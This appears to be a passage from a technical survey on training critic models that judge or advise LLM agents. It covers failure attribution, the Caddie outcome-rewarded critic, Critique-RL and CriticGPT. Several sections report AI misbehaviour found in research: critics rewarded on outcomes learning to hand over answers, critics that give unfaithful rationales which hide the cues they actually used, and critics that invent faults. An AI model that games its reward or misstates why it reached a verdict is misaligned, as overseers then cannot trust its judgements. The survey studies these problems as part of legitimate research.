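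Saeidi and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing annotators to judge only by what has appeared in the conversation so far. An annotator who follows this instruction and knows that the kettle should be returned will look more closely at a refund on a different order. The evidence against that refund is in the conversation, so the critic can find it too.

That safeguard is reasonable but weak, because it relies on a model ignoring something it has just read. The researchers do not report checking whether it did. They could have annotated a sample of actions with and without the plan and examined the verdicts that changed.

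The checkers that see the plan must also explain "what and why, not where you read it", and they may not name the plan. This keeps references to a missing document out of the critic's training text, but it would also make leaks hard to find afterwards, because a fact from the plan looks the same in the finished rationale as a fact from the customer.

Zeng and colleagues give the annotator in their simulated web shop a somewhat better rule. The annotator may not use words such as "gold" or "target", and it must justify each objection from the customer's stated request. It could still choose its verdict from the hidden answer and then search for a visible reason, but the agent would at least learn from a reason it could have found itself.

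*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a system for diagnosing failed runs, applies a stricter test. It discards a suspected error unless the model can quote both the agent's wrong statement or action and the instruction, observation or earlier text that contradicts it. CAST could adopt this test by having a program search the conversation and the rules for each quotation and reject any rationale whose evidence appears only in the plan.

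### Finding the faulty step without an answer key

Research on failure attribution gives some idea of how well models do without a plan. The model reads a failed trajectory and names the step that caused the failure. This is easier than a critic's job because the model knows that the run failed and can read it to the end. But only one step counts as correct, so a model that names a real error that didn't cause the failure scores zero. Qi and colleagues found an average of 7.6 errors per run in 50 failed runs from other benchmarks. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors that had not caused the failure.

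Much of this research uses 184 failed runs from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Most come from automatically generated teams of agents, and the rest, which are much longer, come from hand-built teams. The paper also tested a simple kind of privileged information, the correct answer to the task. When a model went through the shorter runs step by step, knowing the answer raised its accuracy from 15.3% to 25.5%. On the longer runs, accuracy was 8.8% without the answer and 7.0% with it. A final answer is much less informative than a plan because it doesn't contain the steps that lead to it.

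Later methods that aren't given the answer do better. *FALAT* (2026), which follows the dependencies between steps, reached 46.0% on the shorter runs and 29.1% on the longer ones. SOAP, introduced in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), reached 47.6% and 34.5% on held-out halves of the same sets. It comes closer than CAST to extracting judgements of single steps from outcomes, because it learns from a collection of runs known only to have failed.

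SOAP passes each step through a language model and records the model's internal activations as a vector v. It then computes the main directions along which these vectors vary. Even failed runs consist mostly of ordinary steps, so ordinary steps largely determine these directions. Faulty steps tend to align with them less. A step's suspicion score is roughly 1/q(v), where q(v) is the average squared projection of v onto a chosen band of directions.

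These scores alone tend to pick a step that is too late. A wrong click may look harmless, while the error messages and failed retries after it stand out. SOAP therefore passes some of the suspicion back to earlier steps:

S̃_i = S_i + γB_i

S_i is the step's own score, and B_i is an average of the scores of later steps, weighted by the model's attention to step i when processing them. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much B_i counts. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used human step labels on a fifth of the runs to choose γ and the other settings, so the method still relies on some human labels. It also produces only a number for each step, so a developer who wanted to train a critic would still need another model to write the rationales.

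Two studies used the customer-service tasks. On their 39 retail failures, Barke and colleagues found that GPT-5 identified the right step 29.9% of the time. They had a model turn the tool descriptions, the shop's rules and the conversation so far into specific checks, such as whether the number of T-shirts the agent reports matches the tool's output. Giving GPT-5 a list of the failed checks raised its accuracy to 42.7%. Qi and colleagues tested their system on 400 failed τ²-Bench conversations. It reached 52.8%, barely more than the 52.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro with a simple prompt, though it ran on a weaker model that scored only 42.8% by itself. On coding tasks with an average of 120 steps, the system reached 24.4%.

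Barke and colleagues also classified the cause of each retail failure. In a third of the runs, the agent lacked information that it needed at the critical point. The judge never identified this cause correctly in their tests. Such failures are difficult for CAST to handle. If the agent couldn't have known what was missing, the conversation may not contain any invalid action, and an annotator who blames one anyway has probably taken the reason from the plan. If the agent should have asked another question, the fault is an omission, which is harder to assign to one step.

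A critic that works before execution also cannot see the rest of the conversation. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that predict from the first part of a τ-bench conversation whether it will fail. The methods scored between 0.54 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every failed run is rated riskier than every successful one. Access to the whole conversation raised the best score only to about 0.67, so the missing ending was not the main problem. Judging an action also differs from predicting an outcome, because a critic could recognise an unconfirmed refund without knowing how the conversation will end.

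### Human labels with machine-written reasons

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, started from human labels instead of reference plans. They judged a step by what the agent knew at the time, as CAST does, but counted it as a mistake only if it changed something and led away from any solution. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each of about 2,500 runs, mostly coding and terminal tasks, and agreed on where it was well beyond chance.

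Of six frontier models tested on a selection of these runs, the best found the exact first mistake in only 26.8% of failed coding runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. Counting answers within three steps of the mistake raised the best scores to about half. Newer models may do better.

The researchers then trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 of the labelled runs. The labels came without reasons, so the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the correct label for every step and had it explain them in an analysis of each run. It repeated this until its verdicts matched all the labels. The researchers first trained Scout to imitate these analyses. They then had Scout write its own and used GRPO to reward those whose verdicts agreed with the human labels.

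For a failed run, the reward was

r = 0.7 · R_c · R_i + 0.3 · 1[right about whether the run failed]

where R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout left alone and R_i is the share of wrong steps that it caught. Suppose a run has 28 correct steps and 2 wrong ones. If Scout approves everything, R_c is 1 and R_i is 0. An average of the two would still give it half marks, but the product is 0, and so is the product if Scout objects to everything. The second term gives Scout something to learn from before it can find any particular mistake.

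Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the much larger frontier models, and it could also locate failures in scientific tasks, which were absent from its training. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to find faulty steps from reliable labels. The evidence that its explanations are correct is weaker, because Gemini 3 Flash was given every verdict before it wrote its analysis, and the filter compared only verdicts. An analysis that identified the right step as faulty but gave the wrong reason would therefore have gone into the training data.

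## Training a critic by the results of its advice

A developer can also train a critic by having it advise an agent partway through a task, letting the agent carry on, and rewarding the critic if the task succeeds. This method doesn't need reference plans, model-written rationales or verdicts on single steps. Polezhaev and colleagues train their critic, Caddie, this way, and the only feedback they need comes from the grader that checks the finished task. The agent stays frozen, meaning that training never changes its parameters.

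### How Caddie trains its critic

Each round begins with the frozen agent working on a task alone. The algorithm stops it at a random step t, between 1 and 10 in the question-answering tasks. Let s_t be the agent's instructions and everything it has seen and done so far. The agent has not yet chosen its next action, a_t.

The critic starts out as a copy of Qwen3-4B. It reads s_t and writes G = 16 different critiques. A critique in the wrong format gets a reward of −1 at once. For every other critique, the algorithm restores the task to step t, adds the critique to the conversation and lets the agent continue to the end. It can do this N times per critique, and the reward is the average outcome:

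R_i = (1/N) Σ_n Y_{i,n}

Here Y_{i,n} is 1 if the n-th continuation after critique i succeeded and 0 if it failed. In the main experiments N is 1, so R_i is the outcome of a single continuation. The algorithm then compares the critiques by turning each reward into an advantage A_i, as in GRPO.

Suppose G is 4 and the algorithm stops the shop's agent just before the lamp refund:

| Advice in the critique | What the agent then does | R_i | A_i |
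|---|---|---|---|
| Find the kettle's order and ask for a yes | Refunds the kettle | 1 | +1 |
| Issue the refund now | Refunds the lamp | 0 | −1 |
| Look up the tracking number first | Does so, then refunds the lamp | 0 | −1 |
| Ask the customer to confirm the item | Learns of the mistake, refunds the kettle | 1 | +1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so a success gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a failure gets −1. Training makes the two successful critiques more probable and the other two less probable.

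If the algorithm stopped the agent one step later, after the lamp refund, no advice could make the task succeed, so all four rewards would be 0. A GRPO group with equal rewards provides no training signal, so Caddie discards such groups and samples others until the batch is full.

The update itself uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO, which maximises

J = (1/M) Σ_i Σ_j min[ρ_{ij} A_i, clip(ρ_{ij}, 0.80, 1.28) A_i]

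where j runs over the tokens of critique i, and M is the total number of tokens in the group's critiques. The ratio ρ_{ij} is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the critic wrote it. Raising the probability of a token in a good critique increases J until the ratio reaches 1.28, and lowering that of a token in a bad one increases J until it reaches 0.80. These limits keep a single lucky group from changing the critic too much. Only the critic's own tokens enter the sum.

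One continuation is a noisy test of a critique because success depends partly on luck. If one critique leads to success 70% of the time and another 40% of the time, comparing a single continuation of each ranks them correctly in 42% of cases, wrongly in 12%, and as tied in the rest. If a critique's true success rate is q, the variance of R_i over N continuations is q(1 − q)/N, so using five continuations instead of one would cut the variance to a fifth. Polezhaev and colleagues tried N = 5 and got similar final performance with more computation. The errors seem to average out over many groups.

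This procedure is the rewind experiment that Zhang proved unbiased, applied to advice instead of actions. However, it compares critiques only with one another, not with giving no advice. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried subtracting the agent's success rate without advice instead of the group mean. That version improved faster at first and later fell behind, but they compared the two on only 20 tasks, too few to show which is better.

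### Gains over no critic

The researchers tested Caddie on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining two to four facts, and on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the trained critic raised success on MuSiQue from 21.6% to 46.9% when the agent searched 20 supplied passages, and from 10.4% to 21.1% when it searched Wikipedia. On ALFWorld, success rose from 23.8% to 49.7%, although the critic had trained on only three of the game's six kinds of chore. Success was lower in all three settings when the critic was the same model prompted to criticise but not trained.

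These figures come from eight attempts at each of 200 questions or 134 games. Their standard errors are about two to three points, so chance cannot explain gains of 25 points. The agent decided when to call the critic, up to three times per attempt. Its prompt strongly encouraged the agent to use the critic and told it to consider at least one call.

The timing of the advice makes a large difference. In separate runs on the supplied passages, the researchers forced a single critique at a fixed step. Qwen3-4B succeeded 17.8% of the time when the critique came at step 3 and 30.9% when it came at step 4. Some differences between steps can be explained, as when advice arrives after an airline agent has already committed to the wrong booking, but others remain unexplained.

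A developer who can change the agent's parameters could train the agent instead of a critic. When Polezhaev and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B's success rate on the supplied passages rose from 21.6% to 49.7%. That is slightly better than the untrained agent with a trained critic, and it doesn't require a second model at run time. The two methods can also be combined. After the agent had stopped improving, the researchers froze it and trained a new critic on its continuations, which raised the success rate to 63.6%.

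That result depended on the new critic. The old one, trained with the agent's earlier version, added only 2 points. Training had presumably removed many of the agent's mistakes that the old critic could correct, which is one reason some methods update the critic together with the policy. On Wikipedia search, though, the old critic did about as well as the new one, with gains of 4.8 and 3.7 points.

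### Transfer to other agents and tasks

Caddie would be more useful if one critic could advise many agents. Polezhaev and colleagues paired the MuSiQue critics with three larger models not used in training. With supplied passages, the success rate rose from 28.4% to 41.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 46.6% to 55.9% for Qwen3.8-27B, and from 38.6% to 51.0% for Moonshot's Kimi K3. With Wikipedia search, Kimi K3 gained 6.2 points, while the other two each gained less than one point, well within the noise.

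Surprisingly, a critic with 4 billion parameters can help a model like Kimi K3. One possible reason is that MuSiQue's grader accepts an answer only if it matches a reference after minor clean-up, such as removing articles and punctuation. Advice on when to stop searching and give a short answer could therefore raise the score without adding any knowledge.

The harder test was to use the same two critics on entirely different tasks. DeepDive consists of difficult questions that need web search, and the other tests are the retail and airline parts of τ³-Bench. Success rates are in per cent:

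| Agent | Task | No critic | Critic trained on supplied passages | Critic trained on Wikipedia search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | DeepDive | 27.0 | 29.1 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Retail | 44.7 | 45.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Airline | 31.3 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepDive | 48.8 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Retail | 50.3 | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Airline | 74.4 | 75.6 | 78.1 |

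Eleven of the twelve changes are positive. The exception is the larger agent on DeepDive, where the critic trained on supplied passages lowered success by 4.3 points. Each figure has a standard error of roughly one to three points, so that loss and several of the small gains could be due to chance. The larger agent's retail gains of 8 to 9 points are more convincing, but they come from only 40 tasks. The standard errors reflect variation across repeated attempts at those tasks, not how the results might differ on other tasks.

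On DeepDive, the critic mostly recommended another search or told the agent to answer, while in customer service it more often recommended checking the account, asking the customer or carrying out an action. The small agent tended to stop searching too early and gained most from suggestions of what to look for. The larger agent tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and gained most from advice to answer. These comparisons cover only attempts in which the agent chose to ask for help, so they can't show that the advice caused the difference.

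### Earlier critics that learned from results

In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a critic to help GPT-3 revise its answers. GPT-3 was more than 200 times the critic's size and stayed frozen. The critic first learned to imitate example critiques. It then trained with PPO, and its reward was the quality of GPT-3's revised answer.

Their simplest task, putting a list of words in alphabetical order, shows why the second stage, reinforcement learning, mattered. The researchers had made the example critiques by scrambling correct lists, and these scrambles did not resemble GPT-3's real mistakes. GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly by itself, but only 38.9% after reading critiques from the imitation stage. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 66.1%, but the fixed instruction "Improve the answer" did almost as well, at 65.9%. With correct critiques, accuracy reached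 75.9%.

Retroformer applied the idea to agents with several attempts at a task. After an attempt, a trained model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and a frozen GPT-3 or GPT-4 reads it before trying again. Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Retroformer*, reward the reflection with the change in score,

r = G_{i+1} − G_i

where G_i is the score of attempt i. An improvement from 0.2 to 0.7 is worth 0.5. The formula credits the reflection with any luck in the second attempt, and Yao and colleagues argue that this luck is small because the agent's choices are nearly deterministic. With GPT-3 and one retry on ALFWorld, success was 97.8%, compared with 76.9% for Reflexion, which uses an untrained model for its reflections. In a simulated web shop the two methods were almost equal after four retries, at 36% and 35%.

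*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CTRL, a critic for programming problems. The critic writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict on a finished program. A frozen model then revises the program, and the critic's reward is 1 if the revision passes all the tests. As in RL4F, the critic first learned by imitation, using critiques written by a model that had access to the test results. It was then trained with GRPO instead of PPO, because PPO's value function gave noisy estimates of how good a critique was.

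Xie and colleagues counted both the programs that a critique repaired and those it broke. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the model solved 7.9% unaided. After imitation alone, the critic's advice repaired 3.5% of all programs but broke 3.0%, a net gain of half a point. After reinforcement learning, it repaired 4.7% and broke 0.9%, raising the success rate to 11.8%. Five rounds of critique and revision raised it to 16.2%. One round with the critic also raised the success rate of GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 20.6% to 23.0%. CTRL's reward does not directly score the critic's verdicts, but the later Critique-RL trains those in a separate stage.

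Like Reflexion, all three methods comment only on finished work.

### Advice for models that cannot be retrained

The method most similar to Caddie is Advisor Models, from *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu et al., 2025). It uses GRPO to train a small advisor, rewarding it with the score that a frozen commercial model gets on the task. In the simplest design, the advisor comments before the larger model starts. For tax calculations, it comments on a first attempt, and for coding agents it adds advice every five steps. Calling a top commercial model during training would have cost thousands of dollars, so the researchers trained the advisor with cheaper models and then tested it with stronger ones.

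The tax advisor, trained with GPT-4.1 mini, raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%, though the test set had only 25 taxpayers. Training was necessary, because an untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%.

For the coding agents, Asawa and colleagues wanted quicker solutions without more failures. An unresolved problem gives a reward of 0, and a resolved one gives

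0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps)/40

so a solution in 20 steps is worth 0.75 and one in 30 steps is worth 0.625. An untrained advisor made Gemini 2.5 Flash faster, but the share of problems it solved dropped from 61.2% to 52.6%. The trained advisor kept that share at 61.2% and reduced the average number of steps from 19.1 to 14.4. With Gemini 3 Pro it reduced them from 31.7 to 26.3, again without a loss in problems solved.

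The advisor brought no significant gain on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Asawa and colleagues attribute this to the larger model already being competent in mathematics, which left the advisor with nothing useful to add. Training the larger model directly worked better where they could do it. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, direct training raised a text-similarity score from 31.2 to 42.4, while an advisor raised it to 39.0.

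Asawa and colleagues also let the frozen model decide when to ask for advice, but it rarely did. Caddie's agents asked more readily, probably in part because of their prompts. Caddie also compares critiques from the same restored moment, whereas the advisor in Advisor Models may comment several times before the coding attempt is scored, so useful and useless comments receive the same score.

Later methods use information beyond the final score. *AdviSD* (2026) trains the advisor on targeted feedback and outcome rewards. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) identifies afterwards which advice would have made the frozen agent succeed, then teaches the advisor to give it through ordinary fine-tuning. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), reinforcement learning also improved a supervising model, whether it planned before the task, steered during it or checked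 the result afterwards.

### Learning from a stronger critic

*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also trains a small critic for frozen agents, but without using task outcomes. The critic comments on a coding agent's work every 5 or 10 steps. It looks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command, and suggests a change of direction without writing any code. It first learns to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. These include critiques from failed attempts, because success depends more on the agent than on the critic.

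After this stage, many critiques were too vague. In a sample of 132 critiques, 67% of the teacher's were correct and specific, compared with 29% of the student's. The researchers therefore had the student write ten critiques at each chosen moment and used a judge model to pick the best and the worst. They then trained the student with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected text. This takes much less computation than Caddie's 16 continuations per state, but it trains the critic to give advice that the judge rates highly, whether or not that advice helps the agent.

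The trained critics raised the success rates of six agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. The largest gain took GLM-4.7-Flash from 21.6% to 37.6%. Alone, that agent submitted a solution in only 36% of its runs. With the critic and a reminder to submit when steps were running out, it did so in 83%. An untrained 4-billion-parameter critic in the same setup raised its success rate to 29.8%, so about half of the gain didn't require training. But for GPT-OSS-120B, the untrained critic lowered the success rate from 20.4% to 16.8%, while the trained one raised it to 34.8%.

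### When the critic supplies the answer

A critic rewarded for the agent's success may learn to do the agent's task for it. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained a critic on mathematical reasoning, within a few hundred steps it began writing out solutions for the agent to follow. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the critic can solve it without waiting for the agent to find out more.

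The reward formula encourages the critic to give away the solution. Suppose a group has four critiques with five continuations each. One critique contains a complete and correct solution, which the agent copies every time, so its reward is 1. The other three give good hints that lead to success in three of five continuations, so their rewards are 0.6. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so the full solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each hint gets about −0.6. Training makes the hints less probable, even if the agent would almost always have failed without them. Hints can't receive a higher reward than a correct solution that the agent always copies, because the maximum reward is 1.

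Copying the critic's answer may be acceptable to a company that only wants the task done. But the critic's usefulness then depends on how well it can solve problems itself, and a small critic would have little to offer a stronger agent. Copying is harder in tasks that require searches or a conversation, since the critic can't know what the customer will write next, but the critic can still dictate the next step. In one retail conversation, Caddie's critic named the function to call and filled in the order number, the new address and the replacement watch. On DeepDive, it told the agent to return the exact title of a paper that the agent had just found. Counting the critiques that contain the final answer would help show how much of the gain on MuSiQue comes from copying.

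Gandhi and colleagues measured copying in a test with Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic on 50 software problems. The agent copied more than 30% of its final code from the critiques in 23 cases when the critic could give details, and in one case when the critic had to stay general. The agent solved 32 problems with detailed critiques and 22 with general ones, so a strong critic can do well by dictating code. Small critics learned slightly more from general critiques. With a small critic trained on general critiques, Qwen3-32B solved 13.8% of the full set of problems, compared with 12.6% when the critic was trained on detailed ones.

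Research on teaching has stricter remedies, because a student who copies learns little. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) uses a judge model to check whether a tutor gave away the solution. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), a tutor fails if it makes a false statement, provides the solution or leaves the student only trivial work. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a fixed penalty to any hint that reveals the answer or a key intermediate result. A developer could add a similar penalty to Caddie's reward, but would have to decide how to distinguish advice from an answer, since "Ask the customer to confirm the kettle refund" is arguably both.

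### Restoring the task, cost and missing verdicts

Caddie can train only where the developer can return to the same point in a task many times. For searches in a fixed collection of documents, replaying the earlier steps is often sufficient. A coding task may require saved copies of files and running programs. In a live shop, a refund can't be undone once it has reached the customer's bank, so the developer would need a simulated shop, and the simulated customer's mistakes would also affect what the critic learns.

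The continuations also take a lot of compute. Training on MuSiQue took about 2,000 updates with a batch size of 128. If the batch size counts single critiques, the agent finished roughly 256,000 partial attempts, not including the discarded groups. Larger agents and longer tasks would require more compute, and paid tools would add fees. Saeidi and colleagues' annotators need a similar number of model calls for their 2,500 conversations, but each call produces one short text, while a continuation may run through dozens of steps.

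Finally, Caddie's critic gives no verdict on a proposed action, so a program cannot use it to block the lamp refund. Its reward also would not teach it to always advise following the shop's rules, because τ-bench's grader accepts an unconfirmed refund on the right order. Advice to skip asking the customer to confirm could therefore earn as much reward as advice to ask.

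## Whether the critic's stated reasons are true

Caddie's reward depends only on whether the agent finishes the task, so a false reason that helps the agent gets the same reward as a true one. A shop that only wants its returns handled might accept this. But if an employee reads the critic's reasons before approving a refund, a false reason could lead to the wrong decision.

### Three properties of a rationale

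A rationale is correct if its claims about the action are true and justify the verdict. It is faithful if it reports what led the critic to that verdict, and useful if the agent does better after reading it. Saeidi and colleagues' critic gave a true reason for approving the swapped grill numbers, but its rationale was incorrect because that reason did not justify the verdict.

A rationale can have any one of these properties without the other two. A critic could reject the lamp refund in each of these ways:

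| What the critic writes | What led to the verdict | What the agent does next | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund breaks one of the shop's rules | The refund is large | Proposes the same refund again | Correct only |
| The shop never takes back electrical goods | A mistaken belief that this is the rule | Refuses to take back the kettle too | Faithful only |
| The order number does not exist | The refund is large | Rereads the orders and finds the kettle | Useful only |

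An employee can look up the order number and the shop's rules but can't tell from the conversation why the critic objected. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing details that shouldn't affect the verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), language models compared pairs of answers with made-up date and author labels. The models favoured answers labelled 2025 over those labelled 1950, and supposedly human answers over supposedly machine-written ones, but their written justifications never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) measures how often swapping such labels changes the verdict and how often the rationale mentions them. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for the systematic production of plausible but unfaithful reasons.

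These tests can expose an unfaithful rationale, but they can't prove that one is faithful, because the critic may rely on a cue the tests didn't change. A developer could run a similar test on an agent's critic by adding whatever its rationale lists as missing. If the critic rejects a kettle refund because the customer has not agreed, adding the customer's clear agreement to the conversation should change the verdict. If the critic still objects and gives a new reason, the lack of agreement probably wasn't why it rejected the refund the first time.

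### Would rewarding success produce true reasons?

A critic rewarded only for later success may still learn to give true reasons. An agent should do better with true information than with false, so true reasons should earn higher rewards and become more common. This argument assumes that the difference in reward is large enough to affect training, and that no other kind of text earns as much.

Helpful critiques tend to be true. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained critics for an actor model that answers mathematics questions. They collected 600 critiques that had led the actor to replace a wrong answer with a right one, and had GPT-4o check them against reference solutions. GPT-4o rated 93.3% of the critiques as high quality and judged the verdict correct in 96.2%. The other 3.8%, about 23 critiques, helped the actor despite a wrong verdict. The sample contains only successes,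 from a critic whose training also rewarded correct verdicts, so it can't show how often false critiques help or what critiques a critic would produce if it were rewarded only for the actor's success.

True reasons may earn only slightly more reward than false ones, because any objection prompts the agent to look again. Suppose the agent succeeds 70% of the time after a true reason and 65% of the time after a false one that also makes it recheck the order. If each critique gets one continuation, the true reason earns the higher reward in about 25% of comparisons and the lower reward in about 20%, with ties in the rest. Learning from such a weak signal would take many comparisons. In *RL4F*'s sorting task, even a fixed instruction that gave no reason did almost as well as the trained critic.

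Another of Xi and colleagues' experiments shows how weakly a critic's accuracy can be linked to the actor's improvement. The actor, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answered questions from TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. Alone, it answered 21.6% correctly. A critic fine-tuned only on example critiques judged 24.4% of the answers correctly, barely better than approving every answer, yet the actor answered 29.8% correctly after its critiques. With a much better critic, which judged 51.1% of the answers correctly, the actor still reached only 30.4%. A reward based on whether the revised answer is correct would therefore hardly distinguish the two critics.

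A critique that gives a correct solution, as in Polezhaev and colleagues' mathematics experiment, can also earn the full reward, even if it misdescribes the agent's mistake.

Even if all of these assumptions held, the argument would support only the claim that the critic's explanations are correct, not that they describe why it objected. The agent reads only the critic's text, so two critics that write the same words earn the same reward, even if one of them objected only because the refund was large.

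### Critique-RL: rewarding the verdict as well

Xi and colleagues found that critics rewarded only through the actor's answers became poor judges of right and wrong. In their setup, the actor gives an answer y to a question x, the critic writes a critique c, and the actor writes a revised answer y′. The function r_oracle is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The critic first learned from critiques by a model of its own size, filtered to keep those that had led to correct revisions. The researchers then tried three rewards on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

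r_refine = r_oracle(x, y′)

r_Δ = r_oracle(x, y′) − r_oracle(x, y)

r_correction = 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong

With r_refine and r_Δ, the critic became too conservative. It turned fewer right answers wrong but didn't get much better at correcting wrong ones. With r_correction, it became too aggressive, correcting more wrong answers but still turning right ones wrong. Each reward improved the critic's verdicts on either right or wrong answers and worsened its verdicts on the other kind.

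A small calculation suggests why. Suppose that advice to rework an answer repairs a wrong one 30% of the time and spoils a right one 30% of the time. Let p be the chance that the original answer is right. Under r_refine, the advice gains 0.3(1 − p) and loses 0.3p on average, so it raises the expected reward only if p is below 0.5. The actor was right on 66% of GSM8K problems without help, so a critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones does best by approving everything. Under r_correction, the penalty for spoiling a right answer is only 0.2, so the advice raises the expected reward whenever p is below about 0.83, and the same critic does best by always advising rework. The reward r_Δ works like r_refine, because it subtracts a number that the critique can't affect.

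Xi and colleagues' remedy is to train the critic's verdicts directly. Let f(x, y, c) be the verdict in the critique, coded as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The reward for a correct verdict is

r_dis = 1[f(x, y, c) = r_oracle(x, y)]

The first stage of training maximises the average of

r_dis − β KL(π_SFT ‖ π_1)

and the second stage maximises the average of

r_refine + β₁ r_dis − β₂ KL(π_1 ‖ π_2)

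Here π_SFT is the critic after it has learned from examples, and π_1 and π_2 are the critics that the two stages train. The KL term measures how far the critic's outputs have drifted from the previous version's. The second stage rewards useful advice and still rewards correct verdicts. The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix, so anyone repeating the work would have to check the code.

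The main comparison used Qwen2.5-7B as both actor and critic. Retroformer and CTRL here are versions of those methods that reward only the result of the revision. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, followed by the percentage of correct verdicts:

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 / – | 75.7 / – | 63.4 / – |
| Fine-tuned on examples only | 51.8 / 67.6 | 78.8 / 79.4 | 59.5 / 68.7 |
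| Retroformer | 52.3 / 68.0 | 80.8 / 77.1 | 63.4 / 70.6 |
| CTRL | 53.9 / 71.4 | 81.4 / 83.4 | 65.0 / 71.7 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 / 85.2 | 87.7 / 90.4 | 65.8 / 78.1 |

The paper reports average gains over an actor with no critic of 9.02 percentage points on these tasks and 5.70 points on SVAMP and TheoremQA, two sets of questions outside the training data. The average gains over CTRL are about 3.9 and 2.5 points. Part of that difference may come from the reinforcement-learning algorithm, since Critique-RL used a different one from CTRL.

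Tests that remove parts of the method give a cleaner comparison. With a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, the full method reached 48.6% correct answers and 82.8% correct verdicts. Without the verdict reward and the KL limit in the second stage, the figures were 47.3% and 77.7%. Skipping the first stage but keeping the verdict reward in the second gave 47.6% and 79.7%. Direct training clearly improves the verdicts, but it improves the actor's answers much less.

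Applying this to an agent's actions would require a reliable label for each action, which a conversation's outcome does not provide. The reward r_dis depends only on whether the critic's verdict is correct, so a critic that blames line 2 for the actor's mistake in line 5 still earns it in full.

### Invented faults

Researchers noticed this problem before they began training critics for agents. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries. People then looked for faults in summaries, either alone or with up to eight model-written critiques. Some summaries contained a deliberate flaw, which people found 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without. The writers of the flawed summaries judged 71% of the assisted people's critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted people's.

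Saunders and colleagues note that a model's critiques can help people even if some are invalid, though too many bad ones would waste time. In this experiment, a person could discard an invented fault before it did any harm. An agent that automatically follows the critic's advice lacks that protection unless it can recognise the mistake itself.

The study also found signs that the models' critiques did not state everything their judgements were based on. When the researchers picked the better of two summaries, the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether each had flaws was a better guide than the critiques it wrote. The gap remained in larger models. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a writer's style and guess that this writer's summaries are often flawed. It could then write a critique that is correct but unfaithful, because it never mentions the style.

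In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, trained a code reviewer called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code, described each one and ranked several critiques of the altered code. Knowing the bugs made it easier to tell whether a critique had found a real problem. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then used PPO to train the critic to score well on it. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

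CriticGPT still invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. When contractors edited its drafts, the rate fell but remained higher than people's. McAleese and colleagues found that models which invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones, since each additional claim has another chance of being right. They could adjust this trade-off by changing the length of the critiques, but did not know which balance would be best for training. They ask whether a critique that identifies a serious bug but also makes a false claim is better than one that makes two true but minor complaints. The first is probably more useful, despite its false claim.

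The most direct remedy for invented faults comes from mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and then gives it a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians supplied the correct score s, and the reward for the verifier's score was

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Suppose a proof omits one case and the mathematicians give it 0.5. A verifier receives the full reward if it also gives the proof 0.5, even if it misses the omission and reports a division by zero that isn't there.

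To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second check, which they call meta-verification. Mathematicians rated the verifier's analyses by whether the listed faults existed and justified the score. A model trained on these ratings, the meta-verifier, then supplied an additional factor in the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

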